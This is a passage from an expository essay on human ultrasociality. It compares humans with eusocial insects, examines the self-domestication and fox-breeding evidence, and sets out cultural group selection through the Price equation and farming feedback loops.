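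Humans did not evolve biological castes, but rulers sometimes created castes. The anthropologist Laura Betzig points to historical societies in which celibate or castrated servants worked for the households of powerful men, some of whom had very many children. These servants resemble workers in a colony more than grandmothers do, because the servants never had children of their own.

### The strict definition

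In 1995 Crespi and the entomologist Douglas Yanega proposed to reserve "eusocial" for species with true castes, meaning groups whose members become irreversibly different in behaviour, and do so before they are old enough to breed. This excludes most paper wasps, whose helpers can become breeders, and most of the mammals that other biologists call eusocial. The human candidates do badly by it too:

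| Group | Do they help raise others' young? | Is non-breeding permanent? | Does it begin before maturity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee workers | Yes | Almost always | Yes |
| Older brothers and sisters | Yes | No | Yes |
| Women past menopause | Often | Yes | No |
| Celibate servants | Sometimes | Only if they keep to it | Sometimes |
| Servants castrated as boys | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |

Only the castrated boys come close to meeting the definition. Their sterility was irreversible and began before puberty, so a palace that used them to look after the ruler's children might qualify. But surgery made them sterile, and the next generation of boys was born as fertile as any other. Worker bees are also the queen's daughters and pass on their genes through the sisters they raise, whereas a castrated servant unrelated to his master passed on none of his genes by raising his master's children.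 Natural selection would therefore not produce more such servants, and the practice lasted only as long as rulers had the power to impose it.

Other biologists would instead drop the boundary altogether. They would place all species with helpers on a single scale, according to how unequally their members share reproduction, and call every one of them eusocial. Humans would then qualify without the argument about menopause, but so would meerkats and acorn woodpeckers.

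Humans are eusocial on the loosest definitions but not on the strict one, and both answers are consistent with the same facts of human biology. The strict definition is more useful for studying transitions because it picks out a change that is hard to reverse. A helper who may breed next year still has interests of her own to protect. A later section explains why permanent castes matter so much in completing a transition.

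Classifying humans as eusocial under a looser definition would be little evidence that human societies are becoming individuals, because it would not show that conflict within them is negligible, which is one of West and colleagues' two conditions. If humans are not eusocial under the strict definition, they have not followed the same path as ants and honeybees, but a cultural transition remains possible because it may not require sterile workers.

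The scales also differ, since cooperative breeding and grandmothering take place in families and small bands, while the partial transition that Carmel describes concerns cities and states. A grandmother mostly helps her own descendants, and menopause gives her no genetic reason to care equally about strangers' children. Menopause may even strengthen the family loyalties that, as Richerson and Boyd observed, compete with loyalty to larger institutions.

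## Did evolution fit human psychology for life in large groups?

Family ties do not explain why strangers can usually share a street without fighting, or why some people will die for a country made up mostly of strangers. Many researchers suspect that natural selection changed human temperament as well as human families. According to the self-domestication hypothesis, humans became tamer much as dogs and cattle did, though no one bred them for it. Other proposals concern commitment, the readiness to treat a group's fate as one's own.

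### Two kinds of aggression

In *Two types of aggression in human evolution*, the primatologist Wrangham (2017) distinguishes reactive aggression, an impulsive response to a threat or provocation (such as a bar brawl), from proactive aggression, which the attacker plans (such as an ambush). Humans are much less prone to reactive aggression than chimpanzees are, and in this respect they resemble bonobos. But humans are highly prone to proactive aggression, like chimpanzees and unlike bonobos.

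Wrangham told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that planned and reactive aggression involve the same parts of the brain but different wiring between them, so selection can change one without the other. Breeders can produce rats with high planned aggression and low reactive aggression, the same combination found in humans. Organised killing depends on planned aggression. A firing squad, for example, needs people who can stand calmly next to one another with loaded guns. Evidence that humans became calmer therefore doesn't show that they became peaceful.

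### From temper to face

The self-domestication hypothesis begins with an ancestor whose groups worked like those of chimpanzees. The top male won his position by beating the others in one-on-one fights, and he fathered more young than they did. At some point, hot-tempered males began to leave fewer descendants than calmer ones, so genes that made males quick to attack became rarer. Some of these genes also affected the body, so bodies changed too, even if the changes were of no use.

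In *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, Wrangham (2019) thinks that reactive aggression began to decline in humans shortly before 300,000 years ago. Skulls from about that time found at Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, the earliest known from the *Homo sapiens* lineage, already have short faces, small teeth and reduced brow ridges. Archaeologists recognise a domesticated species by its smaller body, shorter face with smaller teeth, smaller differences between the sexes and smaller braincase. Modern humans have all four traits, although the braincase shrank only late (we discuss in a later section whether this counts as a loss of parts).

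Biologists call such a set of shared traits the domestication syndrome. Dugatkin (2018), in *The silver fox domestication experiment*, describes a popular explanation of why the traits occur together. Early in an embryo's growth, cells migrate from a structure called the neural crest and help form hormone glands, bone, cartilage and fur. If selection for tameness works by reducing the number of these cells, it could produce a calmer animal that also has a shorter face, floppy ears and patchy fur.

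### What stopped the bullies?

It is harder to explain why hot-tempered males lost out, since they do well among chimpanzees and baboons. Wrangham compares nine explanations, asking how each would stop a strong man who took what he wanted, and why it would apply to *Homo sapiens* but not to Neanderthals. Shared childcare, for instance, explains neither well. Male wolves are often aggressive even though wolves raise their young cooperatively. Those who think shared childcare made humans tolerant also date it to nearly two million years ago, long before *Homo sapiens*.

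Wrangham's own explanation is that language let weaker men conspire. When a man tries to dominate others in a mobile hunter-gatherer group, they first ridicule and reprimand him, then ostracize him. If he persists, the other men may agree to kill him. They can choose a moment when he cannot fight back, so killing him carries little risk. Over many generations, this would remove men prone to reactive aggression while sparing those who were good at planned aggression. Observers have recorded capital punishment among mobile hunter-gatherers on every inhabited continent, and bullies were common victims. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* quotes a similar thought from Darwin's *The Descent of Man*: "Violent and quarrelsome men often come to a bloody end."

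Chimpanzees also sometimes gang up on a member of their own group and kill him. *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* treats this as a serious difficulty, because the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who developed the idea that hunter-gatherers execute their bullies, thinks chimpanzees single out bullies too. If chimpanzees can do this, the ability to kill a tyrant does not explain why only humans became tame. Wrangham replies that a chimpanzee cannot tell another whom it wants dead, find out whether the other agrees, or arrange to meet later. His explanation therefore requires that Neanderthals were much worse at language than *Homo sapiens*, which researchers still dispute.

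Wrangham concedes that it is impossible to work out how common executions were. But the breeder's equation, which an earlier section used to compare genes with culture, suggests that they could have been rare and still made people less reactive. Suppose, as an invented example, that each generation executes one man in a hundred before he has children, and that these men are on average two standard deviations more reactive than other people (fewer than one person in forty is that far above the average). Removing them lowers the average among the remaining men by about 0.02 standard deviations. The average among women doesn't change, so the average for all parents falls by 0.01. If half of the variation is inherited, the children's average falls by 0.005. At that rate, the average would fall by one standard deviation in 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

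That is very quick compared with 300,000 years. The calculation ignores any extra children that other aggressive men had by bullying, but it shows that even infrequent executions could have mattered. So could any other small, steady disadvantage of a hot temper, so the length of time does not favour executions over the rival explanations.

*Survival of the Friendliest* (Hare, 2017) puts more weight on the rewards of friendliness. Tolerant people could learn from a wider circle of others, so inventions spread faster. Hare's closest parallel is the bonobo. Female bonobos defend one another against aggressive males, which lets them choose gentler mates, and Hare thinks this choice made male bonobos less aggressive. Dogs may have begun as wolves that were calm enough to scavenge near human settlements.

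Wrangham objects that choosing friendly partners cannot start the process. A bully whom nobody wants as a hunting partner can take the others' food, as a male lion feeds on the kills of lionesses, and a male whom females avoid can force them to mate. Friendliness is an advantage only if someone can restrain such males. But among bonobos, coalitions of females do restrain aggressive males, and Hare also points to hunter-gatherers who band together against would-be tyrants. The two accounts are therefore compatible, since coalitions could have dealt with the worst bullies and people could then have favoured the friendliest of those who remained.

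### Fossil faces

If men became less aggressive, their skulls may show it, because high testosterone at puberty produces heavier brow ridges and longer faces. Hare reports that Robert Cieri and colleagues tested this by comparing 13 modern human skulls from before 80,000 years ago, 41 from between 38,000 and 10,000 years ago, and more than 1,300 from the past 10,000 years. Brow ridges in the oldest group projected 1.5 standard deviations more than those in the middle group, and up to 3 standard deviations more than those in the recent groups. Faces also became shorter over time.

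These are large changes, but only 13 skulls represent the whole period before 80,000 years ago. Faces and teeth may also have shrunk for reasons unrelated to temperament, such as softer food. Wrangham accepts that the supposed syndrome could be several separate adaptations. The dates are also a problem, since Hare focuses mainly on a change within the past 80,000 years, while Wrangham looks for a cause before 300,000 years ago.

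Recent hunter-gatherers had the shortest faces in the study, and farmers had slightly longer ones. If face length does reflect temperament, living in large settled societies did not make people tamer than living in bands already had.

### The foxes from Prince Edward Island

The best-known evidence that breeding for tameness also changes the body comes from an experiment on silver foxes in Siberia. The geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding them for tameness alone in 1959, and his colleague Lyudmila Trut has led the work since his death. Each year they chose the tamest 10 per cent as parents. Dugatkin, who wrote a book about the project with Trut, reports that within six generations some foxes licked the experimenters' hands and wagged their tails when people approached. In less than a decade, some had floppy ears and curly tails. By the fifteenth generation, their stress hormone levels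 were about half those of wild foxes. Cubs from the tame line also followed human gestures about as well as puppies do, although nobody had bred them for that.

Dugatkin describes the founders as in effect a wild population. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced them to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. A promoter of the fur trade sent 65 pairs to Russia in 1928. Photographs from the 1920s show Canadian farm foxes sitting calmly in people's arms, and some had white patches or a floppy ear. Breeders had even selected for the patches. So the experiment did not create these traits from nothing, and it is difficult to prove that selection for tameness made them more common:

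| Trait | Tame line | Unselected line |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

Most tame foxes have none of these traits, and Lord and colleagues found no evidence that foxes in the tame line with the traits are tamer than those without them. They argue that chance could account for the differences, because both lines descend from few animals. This argument may be weaker than the rest of their case, because chance changes a genetically diverse population more slowly. The Institute for Genomic Biology reports a later genetic study which confirmed that the Siberian foxes share the origins of other farm-bred foxes, but also found them among the most genetically diverse captive populations.

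Trut disputes the criticism. According to Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*, she accepts that some of the original farm foxes were not very fearful or aggressive, but says they made up less than 10 per cent. If the great majority still feared or attacked people after decades on farms, Belyaev's selection greatly changed their behaviour.

The domestication syndrome is also poorly defined. Lord and colleagues compared ten published descriptions of it and found no trait that appeared in all ten. Changes in coat colour, among the most common traits, appeared in eight. The skulls of domestic cats cannot be told apart from those of African wildcats, although the syndrome is supposed to include a shorter muzzle. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* points out that researchers also disagree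 on what "tame" means. Some mean less aggression, some less fear, and others a weaker response to stress of any kind. The paper attributes the shared traits to reproductive disruption rather than tameness.

Despite these criticisms, the fox experiment shows that selection can make a mammal population much calmer within a few generations, provided that some of the animals are calm to begin with. But the criticisms leave little reason to infer a calmer temperament from a shorter face, and faces provide most of the evidence about temperament in extinct humans.

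### A gene for faces, and perhaps for friendliness

Genes might provide evidence that does not depend on skulls. People with Williams syndrome, who lack one copy of a short stretch of chromosome 7, tend to be unusually friendly towards strangers and to have distinctive, delicate faces. One of the missing genes is *BAZ1B*. In 2019 Matteo Zanella, Giuseppe Testa and colleagues studied neural crest cells grown from the cells of people with too few or too many copies of this stretch. They found that the amount of *BAZ1B* affected how the neural crest cells migrated and how active many other genes were. In many of those other genes, nearly all living people carry variants that Neanderthals and Denisovans lacked.

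This is the most direct support so far for a link between the neural crest and the modern human face. The link to temperament is weaker. People with Williams syndrome lack more than twenty other genes, any of which might contribute to their friendliness, and experiments on cells in a dish cannot show how quick-tempered ancient humans were.

People may also keep the peace by controlling their impulses. Hare thinks human tolerance needs both weaker impulses and self-control. He cites an experiment on 36 species of mammals and birds in which an animal saw food inside a transparent tube and had to reach round to the open end instead of grabbing straight at it. Among primates, species with larger brains did better, and humans have the largest brains of any primate. Wrangham doubts that self-control could have been the original cause of tameness, because a dominant male with excellent self-control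 would still gain by attacking his rivals.

Even if the whole hypothesis is correct, it explains less than its name suggests. The executions happened in small bands, where everyone knew the bully and one another. They were a form of policing that made one way of competing more dangerous. But the conspirators still had their own interests and were good at planning together against someone else.

### Generous to insiders, hostile to outsiders

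The economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles proposed in 2007 that human generosity and hostility evolved together. In their model, a person is either generous to other members of the group or not, and either hostile to outsiders or tolerant of them. Generous people make sacrifices that benefit the rest of the group. Hostile people lose the gains from trading with other groups. Those who are both generous and hostile also do the fighting, and some of them die. Within any one group, people who are both selfish and tolerant do best, like the cautious men in Darwin's example of warring tribes.

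But a group with many members who are both generous to each other and hostile to outsiders can defeat its neighbours and fill their land with its own descendants. Neither trait is enough alone, because generous people who tolerate outsiders do not start wars, and hostile people who are selfish will not risk their lives for their group. Choi and Bowles simulated many generations of such groups. The populations tended to settle into either frequent war, with many people who had both traits, or peace and trade, with few such people.

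The model shows that generosity and hostility *could* have evolved together. Wrangham gives several reasons to doubt that they did so by genetic selection between groups:

- Chimpanzees die in fights between groups at rates of the same order as mobile hunter-gatherers do, and their groups differ from one another genetically at least as much. If these conditions were enough, chimpanzees should have become generous too.
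- Human groups last a long time and take in many newcomers, who blur any genetic difference between them.
- Societies that go to war more often have *more* violence among their own members, and not less as one would expect if war selected for kindness at home.

The last point is weaker than it looks, because fighting may teach people to be violent in general, whatever their genes. The comparison with chimpanzees is harder to answer. It suggests at least that war alone was not enough, and that it had to act on something else, such as language or norms. The next section considers whether competition between groups can spread norms even when it cannot change genes.

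Hare also links kindness and cruelty, but he explains the link differently. He thinks selection favoured friendliness within the group, and that stronger bonds made people fiercer in its defence, as a mother bear's attachment to her cubs makes her dangerous. In his talk *The Friendliest Human*, he argues that the mechanisms for friendliness evolved to switch off when people perceive a threat to their group. People are surprisingly flexible about who belongs to their group. In one experiment, nine-month-old babies liked puppets that helped a puppet with the babies' own taste in food, and also liked puppets that harmed one with a different taste. A baby's choice of puppet is hard to interpret, but a shared taste in food is not a sign of kinship.

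### The battalion and the family

Being willing to die for a group takes much more than sharing its likes and dislikes. The psychologist William Swann and his colleagues use the term identity fusion for a feeling of oneness with a group so strong that the boundary between the person and the group seems to disappear. They measure it by showing people pictures of a small circle, for the person, and a large one, for the group, with different degrees of overlap. People count as fused if they choose the picture in which the small circle is completely inside the large one. Fused people keep a strong sense of their own identity rather than seeing themselves as interchangeable members, and they take an attack on the group personally.

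In 2011 the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse, Swann and others surveyed 179 Libyans who had joined the revolt against Muammar Gaddafi, most of them civilians until it began. Nearly all were fused with both their families and their own battalions, but very few were fused with Libyans who supported the revolution without joining a battalion. When asked which bond was strongest, nearly half of the front-line fighters chose their battalion over their family, compared with little more than a quarter of those in supporting roles, such as driving ambulances.

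The survey cannot show whether combat created these bonds or whether the most devoted men went to the front. Some may also have said what they thought their comrades wanted to hear. Even so, the men's devotion to groups only months old had come to rival their devotion to family, which is surprising if one expects devotion to follow relatedness. Whitehouse thinks shared suffering creates the bond, an idea discussed in a later section on the costly rituals of communes.

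Fusion can extend to strangers. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, Americans who were fused with their country and saw the victims as "family" were more likely to help them. But a strong bond with a small group may harm a larger one. The fighters in Libya were devoted to their battalions and to the men beside them, and after Gaddafi fell, several of the country's armed groups fought one another.

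### A switch that also turns off

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Righteous Mind* (2012) that people are mostly selfish but can switch temporarily into a state in which they feel like parts of a whole. He calls this the "hive switch" and describes human nature as 90 per cent chimp and 10 per cent bee. Moving in time with others can trigger it. Haidt quotes the historian William McNeill, who recalled that hours of pointless marching in an American training camp in 1941 gave him a strange sense of personal enlargement. Dancing, collective ritual and awe at nature can have a similar effect.

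Many people will recognise the experience, but its origin is much less certain. Haidt thinks the switch evolved because cohesive groups beat less cohesive ones, so his account faces the same difficulties that Wrangham raises for Choi and Bowles. It might instead have evolved because people preferred partners who joined in wholeheartedly, in which case selection among individuals would be enough to explain it. Either way, the comparison with bees holds only while the state lasts, and McNeill's fellow recruits presumably went back to competing for promotion after the drill.

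The lasting difference between people and ants is that people can benefit from changing groups. A person who changes sides can marry and have children in the new group, while a sterile worker ant gains nothing by serving an unrelated colony, because it raises none of her relatives. People in small-scale societies have always moved between bands, and most people today belong to several groups at once. For such a species, being unable to form new loyalties would have been a disadvantage. Because people can form them, a state can win the kind of devotion that people once gave to a band of forty, but a rebel battalion can win it from the state in the same way.

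## Can competition between groups spread cooperative culture?

People who move to another group take their genes with them but usually adopt the new group's customs. Groups that exchange members can therefore stay culturally different even after they become genetically similar. Cultural group selection, in which norms and institutions spread because the groups that hold them succeed, depends on such differences. Nejad Kourki regards it as the conceptual foundation for claims that human societies have become individuals, because a new kind of individual can evolve only if selection acts on groups.

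### When can a costly trait spread?

In 1972 the geneticist George Price published an equation that separates selection among groups from selection within them. Suppose some people have a trait, such as readiness to fight for the group, that helps the group but harms the person. Let *p* be the share of the population that has it. *Cultural group selection for group-enthusiast physicists* sets out the version for groups, which in slightly simpler notation is

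*w̄*Δ*p* = cov(*W*, *P*) + E[cov(*w*, *x*)].

The left side is the change in the share of fighters from one generation to the next, multiplied by the average fitness of the whole population. *W* is a group's average fitness and *P* is the share of its members who fight. Their covariance is positive if groups with more fighters do better. The last term is the covariance within each group between a person's fitness, *w*, and *x*, which is 1 for a fighter and 0 for anyone else, averaged over all groups (the *E*). It is negative if fighters do worse than others in their group. This version assumes that people pass the trait on faithfully.

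A covariance equals a variance multiplied by a slope, so the right-hand side can also be written as

*A* × *V*(between) − *L* × *V*(within).

Here *A* is how much a group's average fitness would rise if everyone in it fought instead of no one, and *L* is how much worse a fighter does than a non-fighter in the same group. The trait spreads if the total is positive, which means that

*V*(between) / *V*(within) > *L* / *A*.

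Geneticists usually report the share of all variation that lies between groups, known as *F*ST. Calling it *F* for short, the condition becomes

*A* / *L* > (1 − *F*) / *F*.

Suppose 60 per cent of people fight in one group and 40 per cent fight in another group of equal size. The variance between the groups is 0.1² = 0.01 and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so *F* is only 0.04. For fighting to spread, the advantage to the group would have to be more than 24 times the loss to the individual. If the shares were 90 and 10 per cent, *F* would be 0.64, and an advantage of little more than half the loss would be enough.

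If each fighter gives up *C* and produces a benefit *B* that the whole group shares, then *A* is *B* − *C* and *L* is *C*. The condition then simplifies to *FB* > *C*, which is Hamilton's rule with *F* in place of relatedness.

### Genes and culture among neighbours

Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality*, compared cultural and genetic differences between neighbouring nations, because groups compete mostly with their neighbours. The cultural data came from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and the genetic data from a standard collection on human populations. The science writer Khan, in *Unitary mindfulness in collective action*, put their median values into the condition. For a cooperative trait to spread, the group advantage would have to be 311.5 times the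 individual loss if the trait were genetic, but only 14.15 times if it were cultural. The table shows how quickly this requirement falls as groups become more distinct.

| Share of variation between groups (*F*) | The group advantage must exceed the individual loss by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 0.32% (genes, median) | 311.5 |
| 0.5% | 199 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 6.6% (culture, median) | 14.15 |
| 8% | 11.5 |
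| 50% | 1 |

These figures come from modern nations. For ancestral groups, Samuel Bowles, whose model of generosity and war the previous section described, assumed that 7.6 per cent of genetic variation lay between groups. That would make the factor for genes about 12, so a costly genetic trait could spread as easily as the survey figures imply for a cultural one. Bell and colleagues doubt that neighbours ever differed so much, but they grant that populations were smaller in the last ice age, when chance could have produced larger genetic differences between groups. Khan replies that cultural differences were probably larger then too, although he admits this is partly speculation.

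The cultural figure is uncertain even for the present. Within a single country, often only 1 or 2 per cent of the variation in answers to the World Values Survey lies between ethnic groups, which would raise the factor to between 49 and 99. People also don't always act on the values they report. For example, Mukogodo parents in Kenya say they prefer sons but invest more in their daughters.

A factor of 14 is still demanding. If fighters raised 0.1 fewer children each than other members of their group, a group made up entirely of fighters would need to raise over 1.4 more children per person than a group with none. Reducing *L* makes the condition much easier to meet. If a group punishes cowards until fighters raise as many children as those who stay at home, *L* is zero and any advantage to the group is enough.

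### What keeps customs different, and how they spread

Punishment can keep almost any custom in place. Richerson and Boyd describe "moralistic" strategies, in which people punish those who break a rule, those who fail to punish rule-breakers, and so on. Everyone then does best by obeying, even if the rule is as absurd as their example of wearing neckties to work. Two groups in the same surroundings can settle on different rules, and neither has an internal reason to change. Competition between the groups may then favour the rule that serves its group better.

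Conformity also preserves differences between groups. If newcomers copy whatever most people around them do, a group can take in many outsiders without losing its customs. *Prosociality in large human groups more* (2009) quotes Bell and colleagues on conflicts in which the winners routinely absorb the losers. The mixing keeps neighbouring groups genetically similar, but the newcomers learn the winners' ways, so the paper presents culture as most open to selection when genes are least so. Dialect, dress and other markers also help preserve differences, because they show people whom to imitate. Outsiders find it hard to copy institutions whose parts depend on one another, since they seldom see all the rules at work.

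A successful group can spread its customs by conquest. The Comanche of the North American plains took many captives, who became Comanche within a generation or two. A successful group can also attract migrants. In one experiment, people could choose between a group that allowed members to punish free-riders and one that didn't, and they gradually moved to the group with punishment. Other groups can also imitate a successful one. By 1900 German dye-makers dominated the world market with the help of industrial research laboratories, which British and American firms and governments later copied.

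All these routes make groups more alike and so reduce the variation selection depends on. Waring and Wood's second index would fall for the same reason. Selection can continue only if groups keep producing new differences.

### Raids, clans and vanished villages

In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson tested whether selection between groups could be fast enough to spread cooperative culture. They used ethnographers' records from New Guinea to estimate how often local groups broke up or lost their identity to others. At those rates, a custom that helped its group would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups in a region.

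A hypothetical example gives a similar result. Suppose that in each generation of 25 years, 20 per cent of the groups without a useful custom dissolve, all the groups with it survive, and offshoots of surviving groups replace those that dissolved. The ratio of groups with the custom to groups without it then grows by a quarter each generation. The custom would take about 26 generations, or 660 years, to spread from 5 per cent of groups to 95 per cent.

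The estimated rate of spread is fast enough to matter over the roughly 10,000 years since farming began, but too slow to explain changes within a lifetime. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated what group extinction could do, but they did not track a particular custom as it spread because the groups that held it survived.

Evidence about particular norms comes from the Turkana, roughly a million herders in northern Kenya who raid neighbouring peoples for cattle. They have no central authority to order men to fight. Sarah Mathew and Boyd reported in 2011 that the average raiding party had 315 men and some had up to a thousand. Most of the men were not close kin, and they came from many parts of Turkana territory, so personal reputation alone could not have made them all fight. A man who hung back could expect punishment from his peers at home.

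Mathew and Boyd also asked people about imaginary raids. The Turkana admired warriors who raided another people but strongly disapproved of those who raided another Turkana territory, even though the respondents' own territory would have gained from both. Actual violence follows the same pattern, with raids between peoples causing about half of deaths among Turkana men and violence among the Turkana causing about 1 per cent.

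We would expect such norms if whole peoples had been competing with one another for a long time. In 2020 Carla Handley and Mathew tested a related prediction in nine clans from four herding peoples in Kenya. If competition between culturally distinct groups shaped cooperation, people should cooperate more readily with groups whose culture is closer to their own, and they did. But people may prefer culturally similar strangers simply because their behaviour is easier to predict. Both studies describe norms at one point in time, so they can't show how the norms arose.

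Two peoples, the Sukuma and the Pimbwe, live in the same Tanzanian village, which makes it harder to attribute such differences to the local environment. Researchers had villagers play a game in which one player proposes how to divide some money, and neither gets anything if the other player refuses. The Sukuma made some of the highest average offers recorded in this game, while the Pimbwe made low ones. The Sukuma also have an elaborate system of village government that the Pimbwe lack, and the Sukuma population is expanding. This fits the theory well, but a single pair of peoples is not enough to show that the Sukuma are expanding because of their institutions.

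### A simulation of war and empire

Peter Turchin and colleagues tested the theory on a much larger scale in 2013, with a computer simulation of Africa and Eurasia between 1500 BC and AD 1500. They divided the map into squares 100 kilometres across, and each farming square began as an independent society. Societies fought their neighbours, and winners annexed the losers' land and sometimes imposed their own institutions there. Some institutions helped large societies hold together but took resources to maintain, so societies tended to lose them unless those that had them did better in war. Military technologies based on the horse, such as chariots and cavalry, spread from the Eurasian steppe and made war more intense.

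The researchers then compared the simulated large states with a historical record of where and when such states existed. The model accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in the record. When they removed the spread of military technology from the model, it accounted for only 16 per cent.

Few theories about the origin of large states have faced such an explicit test, and the gap between the two versions suggests that the geography of war mattered a great deal. It is weaker evidence that war spread cooperative institutions, because the historical record contained the locations of large states but not their institutions. Horses might also have produced empires by making it easier to conquer and control distant places, with little change in people's norms. And war may not have been the main cause. A 2022 test, described in the next section, examined that possibility by comparing war with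 farming.

### Does the word "selection" add anything?

In his 2012 essay *The False Allure of Group Selection*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that competition between groups does not spread cooperative culture. Natural selection explains how things that copy themselves with random errors can come to look designed. Institutions change largely because people deliberately redesign them, and people judge a society's success by its wealth or power rather than by how many copies of itself it leaves. On this view, an account of how Rome defeated its neighbours with better institutions is ordinary history, and "group selection" is only a new name for it. Pinker adds that states often win wars with soldiers they forced or deceived into fighting, so victory is not evidence that people evolved to sacrifice themselves.

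Supporters reply that institutions are inherited even when people modify them. Thomas Currie and colleagues used a family tree of Austronesian languages to reconstruct how political organisation changed across South-East Asia and the Pacific. In the model that fitted best, societies became more or less complex one step at a time. If leaders could redesign their societies at will, we would expect more sudden jumps. But selection requires more than gradual inheritance, and the tree does not show that groups with better institutions replaced the others.

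Pinker's objection is most convincing for deliberate imitation. A government that copies a rival's laboratories because it sees that they work is just making a sensible decision. The idea of selection explains more when customs spread without anyone knowing why they work, as when a defeated people adopts the winner's customs wholesale. The idea also gives researchers a condition they can check against measurements, which an ordinary history of Rome does not. A later section discusses whether societies leave copies of themselves.

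*The cultural evolution of emergent group-level traits* (Smaldino, 2014) gives another reason to consider groups in their own right. Most models treat cooperators as interchangeable, but a person with a broken leg needs a doctor, not just a willing helper. Many of a group's advantages come from how it organises people in different roles, and no individual has that organisation as a personal trait. The condition derived from the Price equation does not fit such cases well, because it treats the trait as something each person either has or lacks.

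### Were forager groups too few and too open?

The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that selection among groups could have had much effect before farming. Forager groups were few, took a long time to grow and divide, and constantly exchanged members. When only a few groups compete, luck can easily matter more than customs. Khan makes a similar complaint about genetic selection among groups, saying that groups are "clumsy & lumbering organisms" that reproduce slowly and may not differ enough from one another.

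One reply is that the competing groups were larger than bands. Present-day foragers usually belong to a community of a few hundred to a few thousand people who share a language and many norms. If most people who change bands stay within their community, their moves do not reduce the differences between communities. A custom can also spread by imitation, without any group dying out.

This answers the point about openness better than the point about numbers. Direct evidence of war before farming is very limited, and nobody can measure how much the norms of ice-age communities differed. Donald Campbell, who introduced the question of human ultrasociality, thought cultural group selection became important only with the first states, about 5,000 years ago. If he and Sterelny are right, cultural group selection may help explain armies and tax collectors, but it would have come too late to produce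 the temperament and group loyalty discussed in the previous section.

### Cooperation out of self-interest

Others think that people can build cooperative institutions without competition between groups, because they can see the benefits. In the 1970s the fishing grounds at Alanya, in Turkey, were overcrowded and the fishermen were fighting over the best sites. They had not been conquered and had no more successful village to copy, but after about ten years of trial and error they settled on drawing lots for sites and then moving from site to site in turn. Anyone who takes a good site out of turn is easy to catch, because the fisherman entitled to it that day will find him there.

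Institutions can also make it worthwhile to punish cheats. Everyone benefits when someone punishes a cheat, so each person would rather leave the job to someone else. Many communities that share a forest or an irrigation system solve this by letting whoever catches a cheat keep the fine.

Experiments give this view some support. In cooperation games where people can see how others are doing, they often copy the most successful players, who tend to be selfish, and cooperation declines. The experiments show little sign of the blind conformity that early models of cultural group selection assumed. People also seem to punish selectively, when doing so is likely to get them better treatment in future, and not simply because someone broke a rule.

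However, self-interest does not guarantee good institutions. In a study of 16 societies, players in some places punished those who contributed generously to a common fund as well as those who gave little, and cooperation there remained low. This is evidence that communities can get stuck with harmful norms, as Richerson and Boyd's theory predicts. Also, Alanya's fishermen could watch one another and bargain face to face, which the citizens of an empire cannot do.

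Self-interest and bargaining can produce a cooperative institution, which imitation between groups then spreads. For example, water users in California negotiated rules to stop the overuse of their groundwater, and neighbouring districts later borrowed and adapted them.

Few researchers now deny that larger and better-organised societies have often displaced others, as farmers displaced foragers and European states displaced many peoples in the Americas. They disagree about how much of human cooperation this competition explains, and whether it made people willing to act against their own interests. Some supporters of the theory no longer claim that it did. In 2017 Boyd wrote that the theory predicts norms that are good for the group and that people have selfish reasons to follow. He did not take it to imply that people are altruists.

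In terms of the Price equation, Boyd now relies on norms for which *L* is close to zero. This makes cultural group selection more plausible, because groups no longer need to differ as much, but it also weakens the comparison with a beehive. Groups would win by making cooperation benefit their members, who would still have interests of their own and a reason to cheat whenever enforcement fails.

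## Did farming cause human ultrasociality?

Foragers had norms and competed with rivals for tens of thousands of years, yet nearly all of their societies stayed small. Societies of a million people appeared only after farming did. In *The economic origins of ultrasociality* (2016), the economists John Gowdy and Lisi Krall argued that leafcutter ants, fungus-growing termites and grain-growing humans all became ultrasocial because they began to produce their own food. Ants have nothing like human culture, so if farming had the same effect on them, culture cannot be the whole explanation.

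### Insects that farm

Leafcutter ants chew fresh leaves into a pulp and grow a fungus on it in underground chambers. They weed out moulds and feed the fungus to their larvae. The smallest workers tend the garden, larger ones cut and carry leaves, and the largest defend the nest. A young queen takes a pellet of the fungus with her when she leaves to found a colony. Some African and Asian termites eat dead wood and grass and grow a different fungus on their droppings.

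Both groups began farming long before humans existed. The entomologists Ted Schultz and Seán Brady estimated in 2008 that ants started farming about 50 million years ago, and in 2024 Schultz and other colleagues revised the estimate to about 66 million years. All the insect figures here are approximate.

| Farmers | When they began | Size of group |
|---|---|---|
| Ants that farm in the oldest ways | 50–66 million years ago | Usually a few hundred at most |
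| Leafcutter ants | 10–20 million years ago | Several million in the largest species |
| Fungus-growing termites | 30 million years ago | A million or more in the largest species |
| Humans | 10,000–12,000 years ago | Villages of hundreds at first, now states of over a billion |

Humans took up farming independently in about a dozen regions, according to *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, so human farming did not arise from a single accident.

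### How the loop works

In *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution*, Krall (2023) describes a feedback loop in agriculture, by which she means the cultivation of annual grains by humans and of fungi by insects. The first human farmers still hunted and gathered, so cultivation added new tasks to the old ones, and dividing them up was efficient. Harvests vary and grain keeps well, so farmers planted as much as they could to guard against a bad year, which left a surplus in ordinary years. The surplus fed more children, as well as people who did not farm, such as potters and priests. The larger population then needed more fields and had more people to work them.

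The crops changed as well. Wild grasses scatter their seeds when ripe, but people came to grow plants that kept their seeds until harvest, perhaps without selecting them on purpose. Uniform crops made the work more regular and so easier to divide.

As people specialised, they lost the means to live alone, a change Carmel calls inseparability. Krall thinks foraging had no such loop, because people who were always on the move could not let their numbers grow quickly. The world had only 6 to 10 million people when grain farming began.

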